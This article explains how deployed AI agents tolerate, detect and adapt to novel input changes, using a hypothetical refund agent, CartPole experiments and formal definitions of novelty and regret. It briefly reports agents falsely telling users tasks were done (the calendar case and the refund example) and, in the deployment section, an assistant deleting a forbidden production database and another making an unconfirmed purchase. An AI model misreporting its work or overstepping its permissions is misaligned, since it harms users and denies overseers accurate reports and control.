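# Tolerance to novel perturbations of normal inputs in deployed AI agents

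## Tolerating, detecting and adapting to unfamiliar inputs

Tolerance to novel perturbations is an AI system's ability to keep doing its task acceptably when familiar inputs arrive in a form its training never covered. For example, a camera lens might get scratched, or a database might start returning the same facts under new labels. This tolerance matters more for agents than for systems that only answer questions, because agents act on their inputs.

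Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer asks for one, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's written policy and pays the refund if the policy allows it. Every order record has a field called `refunded_amount`, which holds what the shop has already paid back on that order, and the agent subtracts this figure before it pays. After this has worked for months, the database team renames the field `credit_issued` without changing the figures in it. An agent that looks for `refunded_amount`, doesn't find it and treats the missing value as zero will now pay some customers twice and report each case as settled.

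The shop is imaginary, but researchers test agents in similar settings. The retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, gives the agent a policy document to follow, a simulated customer to serve and an orders database that it can reach only through software tools. The score depends on both the agent's messages and the state of the database when the conversation ends, so an agent that is courteous but issues a double refund fails.

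Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report a real case of this kind of failure in *Experience Rot*. Agents first scheduled an event in a small calendar service, listing the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field `guests`. In one run, the agent wrote `attendees` even though its tool definition listed `guests`. The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored the event without participants. The agent then told the user that the event was on the calendar. The same model, run without the earlier task, used `guests` and succeeded.

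### The basic terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to carry out a task. The refund agent observes customer messages, order records and the policy, and its actions are replies, look-ups and payments. A normal input is the kind that developers trained and validated the agent on, which for the shop means a record with the old field names.

A perturbation alters a normal input without changing the task, though it may change which action is right. With the renamed order record, the correct refund stays the same. If the team instead renames a field in the payment tool, the task is still to pay that refund, but the correct action changes because the agent has to write the new name. The correct action also changes in the calendar case.

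Some perturbations change what a name means without changing the name. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that rename a tool but preserve its function from changes that keep a familiar name but alter the documented behaviour. The second kind can easily occur in deployed software. Xu and colleagues compared interfaces for the task manager Todoist and found that the highest priority is 1 in some and 4 in others. A refund agent that moved between two such conventions would see nothing unusual in the record.

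A perturbation is novel if the agent encountered nothing of that kind before deployment. Novelty therefore depends on what counts as the same kind, which is hard to define for an agent built on a language model. The model's general training probably included thousands of database schemas, so renaming in general may not be new to it, even if every refund it handled used the old names.

Researchers often discuss this as distribution shift, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of data between training and deployment. The term is broader than perturbation. If the shop gets twice as many returned coats in January, the statistics of its inputs have shifted even though every record looks normal. One renamed record among a million barely changes those statistics, but the agent can still pay that customer twice. Environment robustness,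 a term used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is a closer match. It refers to how well an agent's success rate holds up when its surroundings change without any change in meaning, through reordered fields, new date formats or renamed parameters. One of the paper's examples of brittleness is an agent that fails because a database returns its columns differently.

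### Three separate problems

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three problems for an agent operating outside the laboratory: tolerating novel perturbations of normal input, detecting that the input includes something novel, and adapting to it. The paper mainly develops a formal theory of novelty, but the distinction is useful even without the mathematics, because a system can succeed at one of these problems and fail at another.

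The refund agent might read the altered record, take the figure under `credit_issued` for the earlier refund, and pay the correct remainder. If it raises no flag and stores nothing, it has tolerated the change without detecting it or adapting to it. A more cautious design compares each record with a list of known fields, finds that `credit_issued` is not on the list, and hands the case to a member of staff. This design detects the change without tolerating it, so the customer has to wait, as do later customers until somebody updates the list. An agent built to adapt may do worse than either at first. It might pay forty double refunds before the accounts department complains, then read the new label correctly from the forty-first case on.

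Experiments support the distinction between tolerance and detection. Boult and colleagues studied a standard control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent chose each push by simulating its effect, using fixed values for gravity, pole length and other physical properties. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole's length within reasonable bounds, the agent kept simulating with the old, incorrect values but balanced the pole just as well. A steady sideways force on the cart made it perform worse, because such a force changes which push is correct, while a moderate change in gravity mostly does not.

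DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on novelty from 2019 to 2023 in which some teams built the agents and others devised the unexpected changes. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) review the programme in *Introduction to open-world AI* and report that performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. Some agents that had no means of adapting still performed well because their method did not rely on the details that had changed.

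Detecting a problem also does not guarantee that an agent can tolerate it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 30 runs in which an agent had solved a task in its original form but failed it after its instructions, context or tools were altered. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked in its written reasoning that anything might be wrong, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, the agent clearly stated a problem, but concluded that it could not finish the task and stopped without asking the user or checking the source again. The audit covered only failures, so it does not show how often a suspicion leads to recovery.

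Adaptation can also reduce tolerance. The calendar agents failed because of what they had learned on the job. Across the changes tested in *Experience Rot*, agents with experience of the old interface failed on most tasks, while agents without it mostly succeeded. An agent that adapts quickly to each version of a system may be poorly prepared for the next one.

For the shop, tolerance means that the agent's performance stays within a stated limit of the best available action, whether or not the agent notices the new label. The shortfall is called regret. Detection is a reasonable second best where staff are on hand, since a delayed refund costs less than a double one.

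### Noise, attacks and new objects

Customers' misspellings are random noise of a familiar kind. The shop's transcripts contain thousands of them, so the developers can estimate how often they occur, even though new ones will not match the old ones letter for letter. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes known unknowns, which are uncertainties a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its models leave out. For the refund agent, misspellings are known unknowns, while the renamed field is an unknown unknown if nobody planned for it.

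An alteration that is novel for one system can be routine for another. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test for image classifiers from 15 types of corruption, including fog, motion blur and pixelation. They discourage researchers from training on those corruptions, because the test is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the classifier, and fog is no longer new to a classifier trained on the fog images.

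Unlike a novel perturbation, an attack is chosen to make the agent fail. A fraudster who tries wordings until one triggers a payment is attacking the agent, whereas the database team had no such aim when it chose `credit_issued`. The line is not always sharp, since a customer who discovers the double refunds can go back and ask for more, but the two call for different measures of success. Average-case robustness is the success rate over the alterations an agent is likely to meet, weighted by frequency. Worst-case robustness is the success rate under the most damaging alteration that some limit allows. An agent that handles 99 of 100 equally common renamings perfectly, but gets every record wrong under the other one, has an average-case score of 99% and a worst-case score of zero.

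For an image classifier $f$, tested on images $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a data source $\mathcal{D}$, Hendrycks and Dietterich write the average-case measure as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$ according to its approximate frequency in the world. The worst-case measure is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

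where $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels and $b$ is a small budget for its size. Neither formula carries over neatly to the refund agent. The average needs frequencies, and nobody has frequencies for alterations of a kind not yet seen. The minimum needs a measure of size, and it is unclear how large a change from `refunded_amount` to `credit_issued` is. Work on accidental perturbations nevertheless leans towards the average case, and Rabanser and colleagues, who study natural variation and incidental faults, leave attacks out of their scope.

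Entirely new objects and tasks require a different response. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather. Snow changes the conditions, which researchers call a covariate shift, and the system should still recognise a car as a car. A deer is a semantic shift if the system has never learned about deer, and the system should reject the input instead of forcing it into a known class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can involve both, as a deer in the snow does. In the shop, a renamed field resembles the snow. A request to repair a kettle under warranty resembles the deer, so it would be a mistake for the agent to "tolerate" it by issuing a refund.

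The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes semantic shift, illustrated here by the deer, as the main target of detection research. However, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods relied so heavily on changes in conditions that they could easily mistake familiar objects in new conditions for unfamiliar ones. If the refund agent used a detector with that weakness, it might send every case to staff the morning after the renaming, including those it would have handled correctly.

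### Why deployment makes tolerance a requirement

Dietterich gives two reasons why designers cannot solve the problem by listing every alteration in advance and training for each. The first is an old difficulty in AI called the qualification problem: nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. A car with fuel, a charged battery and working parts still will not start if there is a potato in the tailpipe. The second is that, even if a complete list were possible, learning a model of every aspect of the world would take an enormous amount of data, because a learned model's error rate rises roughly with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

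This argument also applies to software, because the interfaces that agents depend on keep changing after deployment. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) examined 11 official changelog entries from 2022 to 2026, published by the note-taking service Notion and the payments company Stripe. Six matched the changes they had simulated in documentation, examples, parameters and schemas. Three more added or merged neighbouring tools or endpoints, and two were deeper restructurings. Eleven entries are too few to show how common each type is, but they show that such changes happen at large providers. A developer who reads such a list can train an agent to handle renaming, which is then no longer novel, but the next kind of change will not be on the list.

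An agent's mistakes can also affect its later work, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. Lv and colleagues describe how a disturbance at one step enters the agent's history and affects every later decision, so that errors compound. Suppose the refund agent misreads a record, computes the wrong sum, pays it, and writes in the customer's file that the refund was correct. The next conversation with that customer starts from that note. *AgentPerturb* gives an example in which an outdated policy document leads an agent to approve a forbidden refund, a transaction that can't be reversed.

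Rabanser and colleagues list cases where agents in real use did damage. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They cite these cases to show the harm an agent's failure can do, and do not trace either to a perturbed input. Greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report. Older safety-critical industries require robustness in their rules. US aviation regulators, for example, require tests of aircraft sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

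## What makes an input novel: formal definitions

Before a shop can require its refund agent to tolerate novel perturbations, someone has to decide which inputs are novel. Boult and colleagues, who separated tolerance from detection and adaptation, also offer a general framework for this decision. It lists the components that a definition of novelty needs, such as a description of the world and a way of comparing situations. Anyone who fills in these components for a particular task gets what the paper calls a theory of novelty for that task. Different choices give different theories, so an input that is novel under one can be ordinary under another.

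### The components

The world state $w_t$ is a list of numbers describing whatever is relevant to the task at time $t$. For the refund agent, it would include what each customer bought, what came back to the warehouse and how much money the shop has already refunded. Whoever writes the theory chooses what to include.

The agent receives an observation $x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t)$ rather than the world state $w_t$ itself. The perceptual operator $\mathcal{P}$ is the sensing and processing outside the agent that turns a world state into an observation. In the shop, it includes the warehouse scanner, the database and the software that prints a record as text. An observation usually contains less information than the world state, so two different situations can look identical to the agent. The operator can also change, for instance when somebody replaces the scanner.

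The agent has an internal state $s_t$, which is its current interpretation of the situation. A recognition function takes the latest observation and the current state, and returns a new state and an action. Some agents reserve a set of states $\mathcal{N}$, such as "unknown record, pass to staff", for inputs they do not recognise. In other agents, $\mathcal{N}$ is empty.

The framework also needs a record of experience, $E_t = \{w_1, \dots, w_t\}$, which holds every world state the agent has encountered so far. This record lies outside the agent and includes things it has forgotten or never stored. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applied the framework to reading handwritten pages and defined the record as the training set plus what the agent had learned indirectly from the validation set. The choice is harder for an agent built on a language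 model, because someone has to decide whether the model's general training belongs in the record.

Finally, dissimilarity functions measure how much two situations differ. The function $\mathcal{D}_w$ compares two world states directly, and $\mathcal{D}_o$ compares how they look through the perceptual operator. Both depend on the task and return zero for states that differ only in ways that don't matter to it. Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because human judgements of similarity break the mathematical rules for distances, such as the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Each function has a threshold, $\delta_w$ or $\delta_o$, below which two states count as the same for the task.

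### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

A new world state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w .$$

To apply the formula, compare the new state with every state in the record, keep the closest match, and check whether even that one is too far away. Observation novelty has the same form:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_o(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o .$$

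Here the new state passes through the current perceptual operator, while earlier states may have passed through an older version. A change in equipment can therefore make a familiar situation an observation novelty. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a static scene the agent has already viewed.

Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any state it knows, or puts it in one of the reserved states in $\mathcal{N}$. It does not occur when the agent confidently picks the wrong state, as the refund agent does when it treats a missing `refunded_amount` as zero.

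These kinds of novelty can occur separately, and Boult and colleagues name several of the combinations. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Type | Definition | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | A customer returns a gift card, which the shop has only just begun to sell. The record shows an unfamiliar product type, and the agent reports that it does not recognise it. |
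| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | For the first time, a customer returns a counterfeit coat in the original box. The warehouse scans the barcode on the box, and the record looks like any other. |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A dirty scanner turns a familiar product code into nonsense. |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The agent handles the gift card as if it were a coat. |

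The types overlap. If the agent accepts the nonsense code without comment, the case is both faux and ignored novelty. Ignored novelty also includes cases where the agent tolerates the novelty without detecting it, so it may be harmless.

Novelty that is imperceptible at first can become perceptible later. In the simulated grids of *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), only a yellow key opens a door at first, and later only a blue one does. Nothing on the screen shows the change, so the agent has to discover it by acting. Boult and colleagues allow observation novelty to depend on the whole history of observations, so the change becomes observable once the agent tries the yellow key and the door stays shut.

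### Where perturbations of normal input belong

If the world state consists of purchases, returns and payments, the database team's renaming of `refunded_amount` changes only the perceptual operator, and the altered record is a faux novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues describe faux novelty as a false positive, which makes sense for a system meant to detect new things in the world. "False positive" fits tolerance less well, because the renaming leads to real double refunds. Glitches, reformatted records and worn sensors all produce faux novelties, and they are among the most common perturbations an agent will meet.

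A scratch on a parcel changes the world, and counts as a world novelty if it is dissimilar enough from anything in the record. A scratch on the camera lens changes the perceptual operator instead. Both can produce the same pixels, and then the agent cannot tell from a single image which kind of novelty it faces.

The boundary also depends on the task. Prijatelj and colleagues gave their system several tasks, including transcribing a page and identifying its overall appearance, such as a standard or blurred scan. For transcription, a world novelty is a character, word or phrase that has not occurred before, so a blurred copy of familiar text contains none. For identifying appearance, an unfamiliar blur or a change of sensor is a world novelty.

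Renaming a field in the payment tool is harder to classify than the other renaming, and may be a different kind of novelty, because it changes what the agent's actions do. Boult and colleagues model the effect of actions with a transition function, which takes the current world state and the chosen action and returns the next world state. After the renaming, a call that used to pay a customer may pay nobody. If the world state includes the tool's interface, this is a world novelty. If it does not, the world now behaves in a way the theory cannot express, which Boult and colleagues acknowledge can happen in real problems.

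### Defining novelty by the change

Constructive accounts start from a description of the environment and define novelty as a change to that description. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that alter them and the constraints they obey, any of which can change. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers is a new structure, and strong currents are a change in the setting. Distorted sonar reflections are a change in a process, because Langley counts perception among the environment's processes. Langley therefore treats a degraded sensor as an ordinary environmental change, whereas Boult and colleagues would class it as faux novelty.

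*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) provides a formal language for stating such changes, which Langley did not. It is based on the languages researchers use to describe planning problems, and it distinguishes R-transformations, which alter how the environment works, from T-transformations, which alter how the environment generates starting situations and scores performance. For example, a new requirement that a manager approve refunds above £500 is an R-transformation, while a tripling in the share of returned coats in January is a T-transformation.

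In this account, novelty is a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues object to defining novelty by experience because two agents would then face the "same" novelty only if their histories were identical. Suppose the shop compares two refund agents, one of which has trained on records containing `credit_issued`. Under the definitions of Boult and colleagues, the renaming is novel only to the other agent, whereas Molineaux and colleagues would count it as one transformation applied to both. For a fair comparison, the shop needs to apply the same transformation to both agents, but it also needs to know what each has already seen. Otherwise it may mistake an agent's familiarity with the new name for tolerance to novelty.

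The best-known list of changes comes from SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty. Holder and colleagues give the final version of the list, which has eight types, and illustrate each with an example from chess.

| Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | Other parties that have goals | The opponent plays an unfamiliar opening |
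| Actions | The behaviour of those parties | The opponent spends longer on each move |
| Relations | Static relationships between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opposing piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | Conditions independent of any particular thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
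| Goals | The aims of other parties | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes that no agent's action directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The programme called this list a hierarchy, but Molineaux and colleagues explain that the name is historical and implies no ranking. Its designers meant the types to be mutually exclusive, but the wording was loose enough that different groups applied different standards. Molineaux and colleagues therefore wrote a formal test for each type. Their test for object novelty requires the change to affect how the environment works or how it scores performance, so a block that gains a colour would fail if nothing depended on that colour.

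None of the chess examples changes how the player sees the board, but the programme's definitions also cover new "representations" of things, so oddly shaped pieces or a renamed field would qualify. Sensor faults fit the list awkwardly, as Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) show in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*. They applied an earlier version of the list to a simulated air attack and put a sensor that stops transmitting under relations, but one that sends false data under interactions. They also say that some novelties fit more than one type, and they list a missile launcher that becomes mobile under both actions and interactions.

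In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) define a novelty as a change to a game's rules or scoring while the players' strategies stay fixed. They wrote 20 changes to the payoffs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma and five to the rules of poker. They measure how disruptive a change is by replaying every pairing of players and averaging the absolute differences in score. Some of the changes are harmless rescalings of the payoffs, so a change can count as novel under this definition without harming any player.

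### Can a list of changes describe an open world?

Boult and colleagues argue that every constructive theory must be incomplete, because fixing the possible worlds and a list of transformations between them creates a closed world by definition, however long the list. They compare their own approach to defining a shape by an equation. The equation $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0$ determines whether any point lies on a circle, even if nobody has a procedure for drawing one. Similarly, a dissimilarity function can be used to assess an input that nobody thought to generate.

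Alspector (2021) argues in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* that a simulator's novelty generator contains every novelty the simulator can test, so a developer should be able to write a program that adapts well to all of them. Molineaux and colleagues say their language can produce infinitely many novelties without experts designing each one, but this does not answer the objection, because infinitely many novelties can all be of the same kind, such as new field names.

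The objection is sound and limits what a test can prove, but a test can still be useful. An evaluator needs a list of changes that the developers have not seen, even if the list is incomplete. For this reason, SAIL-ON kept the people who designed its agents apart from those who devised the changes. An agent that passes has shown tolerance to changes that the evaluators could express, and the shop should not assume more than that.

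The framework of Boult and colleagues is also less open than the comparison with a circle suggests, because its world state is a list of quantities that someone chose in advance. If the list omits the currency of a payment, a switch from pounds to euros cannot count as a world novelty. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, because a novel situation may affect the task unpredictably.

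Boult and colleagues also concede that, in general, only an oracle can identify a world novelty. An oracle is a judge with access to the full record of experience and the true dissimilarity function. The agent has neither, so it must use a learned or programmed approximation. In an experiment, the evaluators can act as the oracle because they know what they altered. Prijatelj and colleagues did this with the labels on their handwriting data, so in practice the implicit definition also relied on a prepared collection of novelties. A deployed refund agent has no such judge, and the shop may learn that a record was novel only after someone investigates a complaint.

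The framework also does not provide the dissimilarity function. Prijatelj and colleagues accept that no universal theory of novelty is possible, since each domain needs its own. Boult and colleagues follow that principle in a 2024 book edited by Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer. The chapter on the general framework is four pages long, and six longer chapters develop separate theories for two cart-and-pole simulations, image classification, handwriting, text and the board game Monopoly, each with its own dissimilarity and regret functions.

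### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The threshold is the simplest thing to vary. Chadwick and colleagues ask whether a missile that flies 51 km is novel to an agent that has been told the maximum is 50 km. It is novel if the threshold is zero, but not if the threshold is 2 km. They answer that the missile is technically novel but probably makes no difference to the agent. They also propose drawing test ranges from normal distributions centred on 50 km for easy novelties, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard. If 50 km is the familiar maximum, half of the easy novelties do not exceed it.

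Whether the renamed order record counts as novel also depends on the measure and the threshold. Suppose each record has 20 fields, and the measure is the share of field names missing from the closest earlier record. One new name gives a dissimilarity of 0.05, which is novel if the threshold is 0.02 and ordinary if it is 0.1. A measure that compares only the figures in the fields returns zero, since the team did not change them, so no threshold will make the record novel. If the database instead keeps the old name but starts storing amounts in pence, only the measure that compares figures returns a nonzero value.

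Whether an input counts as novel also depends on how the measure combines past cases. Suppose half of all earlier refunds were for £10 and half for £90. A new refund of £50 is £40 from the nearest earlier refund but equal to the average. With a threshold of £20, it is novel under the nearest-case rule of Boult and colleagues but typical under a rule based on the average. A refund of £90 gets the opposite results because it matches earlier refunds but is £40 from the average.

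*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared three measures of how novel an agent's successive attempts at machine-learning tasks were: distance to the nearest earlier attempt, distance to the centre of all earlier attempts, and mean distance to them. It tested which best matched human judgement. A fourth measure counted an attempt's links to similar earlier ones, but the paper concludes that this captured the wrong notion of novelty, because an attempt with many links might still be a creative combination. Using the nearest case also has a weakness, because a single freak record makes every later record like it count as familiar. Dietterich (2024) notes that averaging over several nearest neighbours is more robust, and that a further variant adjusts for how tightly those neighbours are packed.

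Boult and colleagues point out that ordinary geometric distance between world states changes with the units of measurement. For their cart-and-pole task, they instead took the action an optimal agent would choose and compared where it leads in two worlds. If no optimal agent is available, they allow any reference agent, but the measure then depends on which one the evaluator picks.

Other researchers measure novelty using the agent's internal representation of an input. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) scores an input by how closely that representation matches the nearest class the agent has learned. This requires no oracle, but the result depends on how the agent divides inputs into classes. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens encounters a tiger. The tiger is new to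 the agent but still fits the existing class. If the agent had learned dogs and chickens as separate classes, it would need a new class for the tiger.

Alspector proposes measuring how much of an agent's internal representation has to change before it can cope, which he calls the representation edit distance. The proposal comes with illustrative examples only, but it brings out a problem for the refund agent. The necessary edit might be a single field name, so the novelty would be tiny by this measure, although without the edit the agent pays customers twice. Alspector also describes a measure that needs no list of relevant features. Compress two texts separately, and call the shorter result's length $L_1$ and the longer one's $L_2$. If $L_{12}$ is the compressed length of the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

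$$\frac{L_{12} - L_1}{L_2} .$$

Two nearly identical texts compress well together, so the compression distance between them is close to zero. A long order record with one renamed field would also have a distance close to zero from the original, regardless of how that field affected the refund.

### Novelty as a broken assumption

The SAIL-ON programme's original announcement defined novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world, a definition that doesn't involve distance. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports this definition and calls it good, but notes that it covers a very broad range of changes.

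*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) narrows the definition of novelty for agents that plan with symbols. The agent starts with sets of known entities, states and actions, and a novelty adds members outside those sets. A field called `credit_issued` would be novel because it is not in the agent's vocabulary, with no threshold to set. However, the paper also assumes that a novelty stops the agent's plan from working. This would exclude the most damaging case in the shop, where the refund agent's plan runs to the end and the payment goes through.

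*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines broken assumptions for language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. Suppose a run $\tau$ completes a task in an environment $V$. Its success depends on a set of assumptions $\mathcal{A}(\tau, V)$ that are missing from the instructions, such as permission to write to a certain directory. An environmental novelty changes $V$ into $V'$, where some assumption $\alpha \in \mathcal{A}(\tau, V)$ no longer holds but the instructions and the criterion for success stay the same. The change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do or how the environment responds. In the shop, the renamed order field would affect what the agent observes, and the renamed payment field would affect how it can act.

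The researchers test for novelty by running code instead of using a dissimilarity function. They keep a modified environment only if the original solution fails in it and an adapted one succeeds. The adapted solution's success also shows that the task is still possible. They contrast this with earlier tests of language-model agents, which mostly start from perturbation families (groups of changes of the same kind). They argue that the dependencies of a command-line task are too varied to list in advance.

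Their definition is better suited to studying adaptation than to testing tolerance in general. A change that leaves the original solution working does not count as novel, so the method excludes cases where an unfamiliar input does no harm. The definition also ties novelty to a particular strategy. Singh and colleagues find the assumptions by examining runs of one model, GPT-5.5, and another agent may not share them. For example, making a directory read-only breaks no assumptions of an agent that never writes to it.

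## Tolerance as a limit on lost performance

A novel input may do the shop no harm. If the database team adds a field for the colour of the packaging, every order record becomes unfamiliar, but an agent that ignores the new field still pays the right refund. Boult and colleagues separate harmless novelties from harmful ones by pairing dissimilarity with regret, which is how far the agent's action falls short of the best one available.

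### Regret in the world, the observation and the agent

For an agent that observes $x_t$ and takes action $a_t$, the regret is

$$\mathcal{R}_o(x_t,a_t)=\ell(x_t,a_t)-\ell(x_t,a_t^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a number for how badly the task goes, and $a_t^*$ is the best action given the same observation. Suppose a customer returns a £60 coat on which the shop has already refunded £20, and the loss is the money the shop pays in error. The right refund is £40. An agent that misses the renamed field and pays £60 has a regret of £20.

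This is observation regret, which compares the action with the best decision anyone could make from the record. World regret, which only an oracle can compute, compares the action with the best one given the true state of the world. The two differ for the counterfeit coat whose record looks like any other. Paying £60 is the best decision based on that record, so the observation regret is zero. The world regret is £60, since anyone who knew the coat was fake would have paid nothing.

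Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues add agent regret in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the conference version of the framework. This is the regret of a particular agent, and it may be higher than that of the best agent with the same data. An agent can only estimate its own regret, even after it learns the outcome, because a good decision based on limited data can still turn out badly. When the counterfeit is discovered, the refund agent might estimate its regret at £60, although it could not have done better.

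A managed novelty is one that causes almost no regret, such as the packaging field. The paper's wording restricts the term to world novelties, which would exclude a renamed field. But its table of subtypes also includes "managed faux" novelties, so the idea extends to changes in how information about the world reaches the agent.

A nuisance novelty is one where world regret and observation regret differ significantly, as they do for the counterfeit coat. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring. In a test full of counterfeits, the refund agent would lose marks for a fault in the warehouse's inspections. The scoring rule can also make the two regrets differ. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, describe a cart that changes colour while the agent receives only positions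 and velocities. If the score requires the agent to report the new colour, every agent will fail.

### A definition built from these parts

Boult and colleagues name tolerance as one of the problems of novelty but give no separate formula for it. Their components are enough to construct one. Let $\Pi$ be a stated set of perturbations, and let $\pi(w)$ be the situation that results when a perturbation $\pi$ alters a normal situation $w$. The agent then observes $x=\mathcal{P}(\pi(w))$ and takes action $a$. It tolerates $\Pi$ within the limit $\varepsilon$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every normal situation $w$,

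$$\min_{w'\in E_t}\mathcal{D}_o(w',\pi(w))>\delta_o\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathcal{R}_o(x,a)\le\varepsilon .$$

The condition on the left restricts the test to novel inputs, so an agent gets no credit for coping with misspellings it has seen thousands of times. The formula does not measure whether the agent detects the novelty. It also covers changes to equipment and software, because the conference version stores the settings of the perceptual operator in the world state. If a field in the payment tool is renamed but the order record stays the same, the evaluator would use the world dissimilarity $\mathcal{D}_w$ on the left.

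Other accounts of robustness have a similar structure. Freiesleben and Grote define it as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on a modifier. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) builds on their work to interpret the European Union's AI Act, and examines what must remain stable and which changes it must withstand. In the definition above, the loss $\ell$ specifies what must remain stable, and $\Pi$ specifies the changes. *Lost in Vagueness* also makes the permitted deviation depend on where the system is used, allowing less in riskier settings such as clinical decisions. The shop might likewise choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ for refunds than for the wording of its emails.

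Stability is not enough, since an agent that gets every refund wrong has stable performance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) therefore requires that a small perturbation change performance only a little and that performance stay satisfactory.

A fixed level of performance is also a flawed limit because, as *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) points out, a change can make a task harder even for a theoretically optimal system. If an outage wipes earlier refunds from the records, the best available action may be to pass every case to staff, and customers will wait whichever agent the shop uses. A fixed speed target would count those delays against the agent, but regret would not, because it compares the agent's performance with the best achievable under the same conditions.

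Learning theory uses "tolerance" differently, to mean slack in the exact set of perturbations a classifier must resist, as in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025).

### The cart-and-pole experiment

The cart-and-pole task, known as CartPole, is simple enough that dissimilarity and regret can be measured separately. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It does not observe gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of its push or any sideways force on the cart (normally 9.8, 1.0, 10.0 and zero, respectively). An attempt fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

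Every 0.02 seconds, the agent of Boult and colleagues simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, one step ahead. It then chooses the push for which the predicted value of

$$|\phi+0.005\,\dot\phi|$$

is smaller, where $\phi$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\phi$ its angular velocity. The agent therefore cares almost entirely about keeping the pole upright, and gives no weight to where the cart is. It is non-adaptive, so its simulation keeps the physics of the normal world.

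The researchers measured the dissimilarity between a normal world $w$ and an altered world $\check{w}$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_o(w,\check w)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}_{t+1}-\check{x}_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

Both terms start from the same observation in the altered world and the same push, chosen as an optimal agent for the normal world would choose it. The prediction $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the next observation under normal physics, and $\check{x}_{t+1}$ is the next observation under the altered physics. The dissimilarity is thus an average squared prediction error, and it is zero for two runs that differ only in where the cart starts.

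Over 20 random starts, dissimilarity grew with the gap between the true value and the agent's assumed value, for both push strength and sideways force. The sideways force also did more harm to performance the further it was from its assumed value of zero. But changes in push strength, like changes in gravity and pole length, barely affected performance until the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. A large prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how much performance an agent will lose.

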